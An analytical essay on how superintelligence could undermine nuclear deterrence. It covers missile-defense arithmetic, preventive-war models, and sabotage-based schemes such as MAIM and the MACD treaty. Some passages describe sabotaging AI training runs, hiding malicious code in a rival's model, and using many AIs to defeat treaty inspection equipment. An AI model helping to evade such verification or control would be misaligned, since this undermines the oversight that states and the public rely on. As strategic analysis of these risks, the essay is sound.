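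Even if interceptors cost only $200,000 each, adding a missile can cost less than adding the interceptors needed to stop it. If a missile costs $30 million, which is more realistic than $1 million, and burns for 245 seconds, the attacker needs about 150 more interceptors for each missile added to a salvo, which also cost $30 million. If the missile burns for 100 seconds, the attacker needs 1,400 more, which cost $280 million, or about nine times the missile's price. These figures apply only to missiles fired together from one area, because the same satellites can intercept missiles launched elsewhere or later.

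The reversal also depends on how long the rival keeps paying the old prices. If its own AI makes missiles and decoys ten times cheaper two years later, the ratio returns to its original level, and the leader has had an advantage for only two years.

### How the retaliating side could respond

Pimpale considers salvos the most serious weakness of orbiting interceptors, because a surviving submarine can fire many missiles from one spot. He assumes it would fire about one a minute, which would let other satellites move into range between launches. But in 1991 a Soviet submarine fired 16 missiles in under four minutes. A country could also launch cheap unarmed rockets first to use up the nearest interceptors.

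Most large missiles carry their warheads on a single platform that releases them one by one, so a hit on the platform can stop several. In 2017 Russia tested a missile whose warheads each had their own small engine. Once these warheads separate, one interceptor can stop only one of them.

**Attacks on satellites.** A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a 40:1 cost advantage over undefended Brilliant Pebbles, although the anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have since tested probably cost much more. Russia also has lasers that can blind satellites, and American officials say it is working on an orbital nuclear weapon. Pimpale replies that few of these weapons would survive a successful first strike. That is a good answer for the hours after an attack, but the prospect of losing the weapons gives the weaker side a reason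 to destroy the satellites early in a crisis.

Hypersonic gliders don't follow the predictable path that midcourse interceptors rely on, but they are heavy, so a missile can carry fewer of them. Russia's Sarmat can carry 16 ordinary warheads but only 3 gliders. Gliders also launch on ordinary rockets, so orbiting interceptors could still hit them during the boost phase. Cruise missiles fly too low for midcourse or orbiting interceptors, but air defenses can shoot them down, and the aircraft and submarines that carry them may not survive. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to attack coastal cities, but Pimpale doubts that it works yet.

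These measures need time and money, and the weaker power may have little of either. It would probably have some warning, since nobody can hide a hundred thousand satellites. Pimpale estimates that the leader would need three to five years to build its defenses. In that period, the weaker power could shorten the burn time of its next missiles or add decoys to existing ones, but only if it started early.

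### How many warheads would get through

Suppose the attacker has one layer of defense with a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead. Of 39 warheads, about 4 get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them is 0.9³⁹, or 1.6 percent. If the attacker adds an equally good second layer that fails independently of the first, only 1 percent of warheads get past both, and the chance of stopping all 39 rises to 0.99³⁹, or about 68 percent.

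| What the victim can launch | Warheads | One layer: average that get through | One layer: chance of stopping all | Two layers: average that get through | Two layers: chance of stopping all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No submarine survives or receives the order | 13 | 1.3 | 25% | 0.1 | 88% |
| Average outcome | 39 | 3.9 | 1.6% | 0.4 | 68% |
| One submarine survives | 77 | 7.7 | 0.03% | 0.8 | 46% |
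| Average outcome, plus a fifth of silo missiles launched on warning | 98 | 9.8 | under 0.01% | 1.0 | 37% |

The attacker's chance of stopping everything, averaged over the possible numbers of surviving submarines, is about 18 percent with one layer and 72 percent with two. Both figures are higher than those for 39 warheads because no submarine survives in about two-thirds of attacks.

This calculation again assumes that failures are independent, which is questionable. If both layers rely on the same tracking network, and that network has a 10 percent chance of failing, the attacker's chance of stopping all 39 falls from 68 to 61 percent. If the network fails, all 39 get through.

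### How many lost cities would deter an attack

There is no agreed number of warheads that must get through to deter an attack. In the 1960s the US defense secretary Robert McNamara wanted forces able to destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, which would have taken hundreds of warheads. In 1969 McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote that any sane leader would consider it a catastrophic blunder to make a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own country's cities.

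If Bundy was right, even the attacker with two layers of defense faces a 32 percent chance of catastrophe when 39 warheads are heading toward it. By McNamara's standard, 39 warheads would be too few even against no defense. But McNamara was setting a requirement for American forces, with a large safety margin, while Bundy was describing how leaders think. China deterred attack for decades with a small arsenal, which fits Bundy's view better, although nobody can show how close the United States or the Soviet Union came to attacking it.

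The answer probably also depends on what the attacker stands to lose by waiting. A government might risk several cities if it expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence, though in peacetime it would hardly risk one for a better position in the world.

### Why leaders would distrust an untested defense

By the rule of three, a government would need 30 successful tests in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that one layer of its defense misses no more than 10 percent of warheads, and 300 to show that the two layers together miss no more than 1 percent. More tests would not help if the rival's decoys differed from those in the tests, or if its missiles came in a larger salvo than anyone had rehearsed. AI could run millions of simulations, but each would depend on guesses about the rival's equipment.

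Ellsberg's test shows how much this doubt matters. Assume again that nuclear devastation is a hundred times as bad as victory is good, and count any warhead that gets through as devastation. Without missile defense, the attacker would strike only if it were almost certain that its rival was about to strike first. With two layers of defense that it trusted completely, it would strike once it saw a 27 percent chance that its rival was about to do so. If it thought the whole defense had an even chance of failing, the threshold would be about 64 percent.

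## Whether a widening AI lead makes war attractive

Ellsberg's test applies to a government that thinks its rival may strike soon. A government may also consider war against a rival that has no plan to attack, because it expects that rival to become much stronger. This motive for preventive war is strongest during the transition.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

War destroys things that both sides want, so in principle some settlement always leaves both better off than fighting. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of a strong country with an 80 percent chance of beating a weak one. Both would do better if the weak country handed over 80 percent of the expected spoils. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how rational governments can still fail to reach such a settlement. They may hide or exaggerate their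 strength and so disagree about who would win. Or they may have a commitment problem, in which both would accept a deal but nothing stops one of them from breaking it later.

A rising power has a commitment problem. It might gladly promise not to exploit its future strength if that prevented an attack now, but its rival knows that once the rising power is stronger, it can get more by demanding more. The rival may therefore attack even if the two governments agree about their relative strength and neither is greedy. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

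German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this worry alone caused the war, though he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of whatever the two states are dividing, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state fights when

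Δ > d / (1 − d)

If war destroys a tenth of the total, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 30 percent, the shift has to exceed 43 points. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough, which seems to rule out preventive nuclear war. But the worst outcome in this model is ending up with nothing, and a government that expects something worse may reason differently.

### A two-period test

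A simplified version of the argument allows for such fears. Two powers divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state has a probability p of winning a war now, and a win gives it everything in both periods, so attacking is worth 2p − c, where c is the cost of the war. If it waits, the rising state's best possible offer is everything today, worth 1. After that the declining state expects to keep v. It attacks when

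2p − c > 1 + v

| Case | p | c | v | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Waits |
| Good chance of winning | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Attacks |
| Rival can retaliate | 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 | −3.4 | 1.1 | Waits |
| Rival can retaliate, but waiting means ruin | 0.8 | 5 | −5 | −3.4 | −4 | Attacks |

The test assumes that the rising state is very generous. If it lets the declining state keep only half today, the value of waiting in the first case falls from 1.1 to 0.6, and the declining state attacks.

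In the last case, the threat of retaliation fails to deter the government because it expects not attacking to be about as bad. With p at 0.8 and c at 5, attacking looks better only if v, the value of not attacking, is below −4.4. If ruin counts as −5 and a tolerable peace as 0.1, the government must think ruin at least 88 percent likely. But if it could halve the expected cost of retaliation, for example with a partly successful counterforce strike, a 39 percent chance of ruin would be enough. Fear of a rival's AI and progress in finding the rival's missiles are therefore much more dangerous together than either is alone.

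### How superintelligence changes the values

Normally a state that breaks a treaty loses trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this penalty would disappear if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody could then punish the owner. Its author thinks that if only one country develops superintelligence, it is more likely than not to gain such an advantage. Two possible remedies are better lie detection for leaders who sign treaties and an AI that refuses to help its own country dominate others. The second would reassure a rival only if the rival could inspect the AI and be sure that nobody would retrain it.

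Fearon describes an older remedy, in which a rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers once did when they let rivals make compensating territorial gains. An AI leader might do the equivalent by sharing chips or models. Sharing chips would probably reassure a rival more, because a leader that shares its current model can still withhold the next one.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the consequences of losing the AI race depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives AGI. If it does, the loser gives up influence abroad but can still defend its own territory. If the United States lost, for example, it could no longer police the globe and might lose proxy wars, but invading it would remain too dangerous. In the two-period test, v would then be low but not catastrophic, and attacking a nuclear-armed leader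 would still mean heavy losses for the attacker.

Goldstein and Salib expect frightened states to take dangerous precautions if AGI threatens deterrence. States might give more people the authority to launch nuclear weapons, build systems that launch them automatically, or threaten to disrupt the world's climate by detonating a hidden stockpile at home. These measures raise c for any attacker, but they also raise the risk of a nuclear war that nobody chose.

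The leading country may also have a motive for preventive war. If it expects rivals to catch up, it expects its relative power to decline, and Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might attack while it alone has AGI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that war is unlikely, but that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. The test suggests that this is partly because a state that already has AGI probably has a better chance of winning, and expects to lose less, than a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly.

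In the models of Fearon and Powell, a state that expects to keep rising should wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war anyway. So anyone writing a scenario can't assume that a state will wait just because its power is growing.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for America racing to build superintelligence contradicts itself. People who make that case assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states put survival first. If so, America's rivals have strong reasons to go to war before it wins the race.

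### What the game models assume

Root starts with a one-round game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do. Adding any one of repeated rounds, preemptive strikes or the possibility of sudden "wonder weapons" makes the rivalry less stable.

Repetition makes cooperation harder here, although the threat of future punishment usually helps players cooperate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperation gives each side 3 a year, mutual sabotage gives each 1, and sabotaging a trusting rival yields 5. Compared with cooperating, a cheat normally gains 2 in the first year and then loses 2 in every year of retaliation. If the first betrayal permanently disables the rival, the cheat gains 2 every year and faces no retaliation. Fearon makes the same point with two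 gunslingers, since a dead player cannot punish betrayal.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear first strike with a decision to deploy AGI before a rival does. The prize needed to justify the nuclear strike rises with the damage from retaliation. The prize needed to justify early deployment does not depend on how bad an AI disaster would be, because waiting would not make the disaster less likely. In the AI case, "preemption" means deploying first and does not involve war. The result also assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing and cannot retaliate. That assumption would need separate justification if the rival were a nuclear power with submarines at sea.

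### How long a lead has to last

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to turn it into the ability to disarm a rival. He puts America's current lead over China at about seven months and thinks it could easily reverse. If the gap stayed at seven months, China would reach the AI level America had at the start of its program with 17 months of a two-year program left, or 53 months of a five-year one. It could use that time to work on countermeasures.

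IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow rapidly once AI automates AI research, since each improvement would speed up the next. If research became ten times as fast, a seven-month lag would amount to almost six years of progress at the old pace. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the dangerous period lasts only about 14 months.

Pimpale himself notes that even when AI does the thinking almost instantly, a program can go no faster than its experiments. If a ten-year weapons program includes three years of flight tests that nobody can shorten, even an infinitely capable AI would need at least three years to finish it.

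The rival's response time starts when it notices the program. The table assumes that noticing takes a year, hiding launchers takes six months, and adding warheads takes a cautious three years. The time for submarines is Pimpale's estimate.

| Rival's response | Time needed | Ready before a 14-month program ends? | Before a 2-year program ends? | Before a 5-year program ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
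| Disperse launchers and send more submarines to sea | Days or weeks | Yes, barely | Yes | Yes |
| Cover roads and deploy decoys | 6 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add many warheads | 3 years | No | No | Yes |
| Build a new class of submarine | 5–7 years | No | No | No |

Dispersal is the only response that works however fast the lead widens, but keeping forces dispersed and on alert for years is expensive and increases the risk of accidents. Dispersal also might not help against a sensor that can locate every submarine.

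A leader could delay these responses by working in secret, but Pimpale warns that espionage could ruin the plan, and the leader would gain nothing without fighting a nuclear war. An open build-up might make the rival give in without a fight, but it also gives the rival years to strengthen its forces, or to attack while it still can.

### Whether arsenals only buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, another forum essay, accepts that nuclear weapons will restrain an AI leader at first, because the leader cannot be sure that a first strike will work. The weaker state can use the delay to improve its forces, which renews the leader's uncertainty and prolongs the delay. But it needs good AI of its own to keep up, and without it even a nuclear state eventually loses its independence.

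The essay gives a Cold War example of the danger of a sudden jump in weapons technology. If the United States had had a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first.

Whether the United States could disarm a rival depends on the rival. It probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could respond in time. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and armed forces would become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on others, as North Korea does on Chinese coal and food.

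*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also describes how the leading power might win without a disarming strike. It could make a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war, while slowing the rival's industry with attacks it could deny. The main difficulty is that nobody can predict which demand the rival will refuse to tolerate, because its ruler may endure a great deal and then react violently to a minor insult.

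Thirty years after his article, Fearon gives much less weight to economic strength in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not made it give them up. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the poorer side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

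The example of North Korea supports Fearon's view about invasion. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with tens of thousands of warheads, which supports the essay's claim that a nuclear state can lose without being invaded, although the arms race was only part of the reason it collapsed.

A gradual decline may also be less likely than a sudden one to cause a preventive war. In Powell's model, a shift in power leads to war only if it is large within a single round of bargaining. If war destroys 30 percent of what is at stake, a loss of 50 percentage points in one round is enough to cause war, but ten losses of 5 points, spread over ten rounds, are not. Multipolarity could therefore end peacefully if one power outgrew the rest slowly enough that none of them chose to fight.

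Powell adds one exception. A state may fight because deterring its rival forever costs more than trying to remove the threat. If deterrence takes 2 percent of national output every year and the government discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the present value of that spending is 40 percent of one year's output. A conventional war might cost less than that, but a nuclear war would almost certainly cost more.

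### Why earlier leaders held back

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until August 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although some officers and intellectuals favored war or an ultimatum. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 an American military study concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. In terms of the test, p was low and America's allies would have borne much of c. The United States also faced no clear deadline, because American intelligence thought the first Soviet nuclear test would most likely come in 1953.

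The Soviet Union had a much larger advantage over China in 1969. After the fighting on the Ussuri River that March, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had no missile that could reach Moscow. But Soviet leaders could not be sure of destroying every weapon, and they risked a long war against a country with three times their population. The United States made clear that it disapproved, and border talks began in October.

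| Reason for restraint | When it applied | Would it restrain an AI leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few weapons to win | 1945–49 | Only until factories catch up with AI designs |
| The victim could still do great harm | Both | Yes, while enough of its nuclear force survives |
| No sense of a deadline | 1945–49 | Probably not, if the lead is only months long |
| Doubt about destroying every weapon | 1969 | Yes, unless the leader trusts an untested system |
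| Opposition from another great power | 1969 | Only if a third power is strong enough to matter |
| Moral and political objections to unprovoked war | 1945–49 | Depends on the government |

The most durable reasons for a leading power not to attack are the harm its victim could still do and the attacker's doubt that it could prevent that harm. Both depend on the victim's nuclear forces surviving an attack, so history gives little reason to expect restraint in a world where AI has removed those forces.

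Two cases are also very few. Even if leaders in this position attacked 78 percent of the time, two in a row would still show restraint 5 percent of the time. States have been less restrained toward rivals that had no nuclear weapons yet. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. A country that falls behind in AI and has no nuclear force has more reason to worry about attacks like these than to rely on the restraint of 1949 and 1969.

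### When leaders believe a lead is coming

The two-period test uses a government's beliefs, which may be wrong. If a government would attack once it thought ruin was 39 percent likely, a false intelligence report could persuade it to attack before any real lead existed. Such a report would be hard to check because satellite images don't show software.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in the collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. In the same collection, Kreps considers the long period of uncertainty before AGI the most dangerous, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, by contrast, argues that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Both could be right. If the risk of war were 1 percent each month, five years of uncertainty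 would carry a 45 percent chance of war and one year would carry 11 percent. But if the faster race made each month five times as dangerous, the chance for that one year would be 46 percent, about the same as for the five slower years.

A government must also hold this belief at a time when it can act on it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. This uncertainty favors delay. But a crisis over something else could give a government an occasion to attack, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

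Mueller also warns against assuming that the country that is behind will panic. China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy what they can and try to put it to use faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A government with those beliefs would prefer spying to attacking, because an attack could destroy the research it hoped to copy.

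## Threatening data centers instead of cities

A government that fears a rival's AI could attack the data centers that run it instead of the rival's cities or missiles. Data centers are large, expensive and hard to hide. Two proposals try to turn this threat into a form of deterrence. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) as the penalty for cheating. MAIM needs no treaty, but MACD works only if both countries first agree to build their data centers within each other's reach. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* nonetheless calls MACD a version of MAIM.

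### The MAIM ladder

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it. They therefore expect states to try to disable a threatening project before it succeeds, and think the prospect of sabotage should discourage anyone from starting one.

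The possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run (the long computation that produces a model), then to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centers and their power supplies. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, adds more extreme steps, including assassinating leading AI researchers and setting off a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. He considers these far less likely than cyberattacks.

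Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the escalation ladder safer by explaining it to one another in advance, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see what happens inside them. Delaney adds that anyone who favors MAIM should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity, because a rival that can disrupt a project by hacking has less need to use missiles. But weaker cybersecurity conflicts with another part of the same strategy, keeping advanced AI away from terrorists, because a data center that Chinese agents can break into is probably easier for criminals to break into as well.

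*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as both the default state of affairs and a goal. The lowest steps already exist, since major powers spy on one another and attack one another's networks, but the rest is a prediction. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think this way so far. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

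### The three premises

Delaney reduces the argument to three premises, with America as the leader and China as the saboteur. The roles could be reversed. Because Russia can't compete in AI, it might have an even stronger motive for sabotage than China.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. Delaney thinks this is about 70 percent likely.
2. If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
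3. If it does, America will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. Certainty about the first premise would raise the result only to 36 percent, and certainty about either of the others would raise it to 42 percent. The result would reach 50 percent if all three premises were about 79 percent likely. The probabilities are Delaney's personal judgments. He notes that the second depends partly on the third, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

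The 25 percent is the chance that this process slows AI by at least six months. A stable multipolar world would need a stalemate lasting years, which is less likely.

Delaney doubts the first premise mainly because even superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon. If China trusts its second-strike force, it has less reason to sabotage American AI. MAIM therefore matters most when nuclear deterrence is already in doubt, which is also when an attack on data centers is most likely to look like the start of a larger attack.

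### Whether rivals would notice in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. Delaney is more optimistic, because China is good at espionage and American companies probably can't keep it out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated all the American AI companies.

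But a government can know what a company is doing without knowing what that work will lead to. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will become superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could react too late even with excellent spies.

Whether MAIM works also depends on how fast AI advances. If AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within weeks, rivals may not have time to respond. If the transition takes many years, they may catch up, which would make sabotage unnecessary. Delaney thinks the middle case, a transition of months to years, would probably give China time to notice and act.

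Mistaken alarms may be a bigger danger than missed ones. Suppose a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough in one year out of ten. Intelligence agencies detect this 80 percent of the time, but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. True alarms occur in 8 percent of years and false ones in 9 percent, so a government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong more than half the time. The RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns that constant suspicion could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

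### Whether there is a clear red line

There is no obvious threshold at which to attack, so the usual proposed red line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Delaney points out that this too happens gradually, so a leader could advance in steps each too small to provoke an attack. Suppose China would attack if American AI became 50 percent more capable within a month. Growth of 10 percent a month would never trigger an attack, but would make American AI more than three times as capable in a year.

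There are two good replies. Vague limits can still deter, as they do when Russian pilots fly near NATO airspace without knowing exactly what would get them shot down. A state can also reveal its limits as it goes, by starting with cyberattacks and leaving time to negotiate before escalating.

These replies work better for deterring small provocations than for stopping a project at the right moment. A pilot who crosses the line, for example, can turn back. Mazarr argues that a country could block an attack if it reached superintelligence before the attack came, so a saboteur that waits for certainty may lose its chance.

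### How much time sabotage would buy

A strike on data centers does less lasting damage if the target's stock of chips is growing quickly. Suppose the stock grows g-fold each year, and a strike destroys a fraction f of it but leaves the chip factories working. The time needed to regain the old stock, in years, is

ln(1 + f) / ln(g)

| Share of chips destroyed | Stock doubles each year | Stock triples each year | Stock grows fivefold each year |
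|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |

Even destroying every chip delays the target by no more than the time its stock would have taken to double, because by then the factories have produced as many new chips as the country had before the attack. The table assumes that the target can keep buying chips and has somewhere to put them. It also leaves out the research lost during the recovery. To cause a longer delay, the attacker would have to hit chip factories too, or keep bombing new data centers as they open, which would amount to a continuing war.

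The target country can also concentrate its remaining computing power in one company. Suppose the leading company uses a quarter of the country's computing power, and a strike destroys half of the total. If the government gives that company nine-tenths of what remains, the company has 45 percent of the original total, nearly twice as much as before the attack.

According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney puts more weight on subtler sabotage. China might hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim that it had, and American commanders might then be afraid to rely on the model. That doubt could delay the United States longer than destroying a few buildings would, with much less risk of war.

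A six-month delay might matter a good deal while America's lead is only about seven months, provided China kept working in the meantime. But American leaders would see that as an attempt to win the race by force, which would make them less willing to give in.

### Whether the target would back down

Delaney defends the third premise by arguing that most Americans would care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. If China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI, so both governments could present the result as a mutual slowdown. But America could instead move its projects into underground data centers or spread training over many sites. It might also think China was bluffing, since China didn't act on many of its past "final warnings".

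In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn these threats into stable deterrence. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that MAIM creates a new danger, but it doesn't address the objection that the threat is empty. If neither side believes the other would attack, the threats won't deter, however carefully governments manage them.

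### RAND's alternatives

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. He proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also invest in intelligence and in keeping up with AI progress. Most importantly, it would hide, disperse and protect important systems so that its AI industry and the rest of society would be harder to disable.

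*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) starts from the same comparison with the Cold War. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, instead of launching on warning. Under the rideout strategy for AI, the United States would make American AI more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever way the AI race goes and to keep as many options open as possible, not to win the race or slow it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, similarly argues for making resilience and risk management central to national AI strategy.

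Under MAIM, data centers should be remote, visible and easy to disrupt, while under RAND's strategies they should be protected. Delaney considers research on verification useful whether a deal is made voluntarily or under threat, because each side must check what the other is doing.

Mazarr's strategy depends heavily on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single advance will give one country control over the others. If he is right, countries have little reason to attack data centers and much to gain from protecting them. But if one country's lead grows quickly, promises of restraint lose their value for the reasons given in the discussion of preventive war. Strong protection would also leave the weaker side with only two options, accepting defeat or threatening nuclear war. This objection applies less to the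 Rideout strategy, because it also prepares defenses against weapons a rival's AI might produce.

### How MACD works

Plan A tries to avoid some of MAIM's problems by making sabotage part of a treaty. The arrangement has five steps.

1. America and China declare their AI chips and let each other inspect them. Astral Codex Ten gives an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.
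2. Each country builds its new data centers within the other's reach. In the scenario, America builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada.
3. The chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country.
4. AI companies publish their research activity as it happens, so that foreign governments, competitors and the public can look for violations.
5. If one side cheats, the other stops sending the messages and destroys or seizes the data centers. The cheat will presumably do the same in return.

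In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains why he wants both methods of destruction. Stopping the messages is bloodless, but politicians may worry that someone could hack the chips, whereas soldiers are harder to fool. If soldiers advanced on a data center, the staff would probably destroy the chips to keep them out of enemy hands. A fight in Mongolia also seems less likely to start a world war than a missile strike on data centers outside Washington.

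The undeclared 1.5 percent of chips is a smaller threat than it may seem. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo argues that if a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with so little computing power, the open projects could do it in a few months. That would make an unregulated race more dangerous than the secret project.

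### Why a broken deal would be more dangerous than no deal

MACD has to guard against a faster race if the treaty breaks down, because from about 2030 the treaty holds back software progress while the world keeps building data centers. Tom Davidson of Forethought compares the unused potential to dry tinder.

In Plan A, total computing power grows about fivefold a year until 2033, reaching roughly 100 times its 2030 level. Growth then slows, but computing power still increases another hundredfold by 2040. Kokotajlo's team estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway, a period of rapid AI self-improvement, about five times faster. By that estimate, a runaway would be about 25 (5²) times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 (5⁴) times faster in 2040.

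A reader of the Forethought essay objected that some work takes the same time no matter how many chips are available. For example, more chips can't shorten an experiment that needs a week to give a result. The last column shows the effect of this limit if it applies to a tenth of the work.

| Year in which the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of a runaway that would have taken a year in 2030 | Same, if a tenth of the work can't speed up |
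|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 365 days | 365 days |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 37 days |

Suppose the victim needs three days to detect cheating, two to decide what to do and one to destroy the data centers. On Davidson's figures, the 2033 runaway would be 40 percent complete after those six days, and the 2040 runaway would have finished within the first day. If a tenth of the work can't speed up, both would be less than a fifth complete. MACD could therefore work in 2040 if bottlenecks are common, but it would need a response within hours if they are not. The bottleneck objection seems strong, since it would be surprising if every part of a year's research could speed up.

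Under Plan A, companies can study new software methods, but the member governments ban the ones they consider dangerous. This adds to the danger of a country leaving the treaty, because it could start using all the banned methods at once.

### Whether cheating would be caught and stopped

Kokotajlo proposes publishing research continuously so that cheating is detected sooner. An inspector who visits once a month could miss weeks of cheating or mistake dangerous work for harmless research. If everyone can read the research logs, rival companies have a reason to study them and raise the alarm.

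This helps only if the logs are accurate. Davidson points out that a cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection equipment. He suggests that all AI systems should refuse to help with this, though he admits that researchers trying to improve the equipment would need to look for the same weaknesses.

A country that cheats could also prepare for the response by secretly disabling the part of the chip that waits for the "continue" messages, flying in troops to protect the data centers, and copying its improved AI to another location. By then, destroying the data centers would not remove its lead. Davidson would therefore bar each country from keeping military forces near its own data centers or near the countries that host them.

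### Whether the victim would carry out the threat

Davidson worries most that the victim of cheating could respond but would choose not to. If America cheats and China destroys the American data centers, China will lose its own. If China joins the race instead, it keeps its data centers and may still hope to win.

Carrying out the threat would mean destroying more than data centers. A country that kept its chip factories could soon replace the lost chips, and one that kept its robots could soon replace the factories. Plan A therefore places factories and robots where the rival can destroy them too. Davidson says that by the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He doubts that governments would do it, noting that the chip company Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls when far less money was at stake.

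China would also emerge weaker relative to America. In Plan A's 2040, America has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent. Each also keeps some chips in storage, beyond its rival's reach, in roughly the proportions that existed before the treaty. After both sides carried out the threat, China would have about a tenth as much computing power as America, down from over half.

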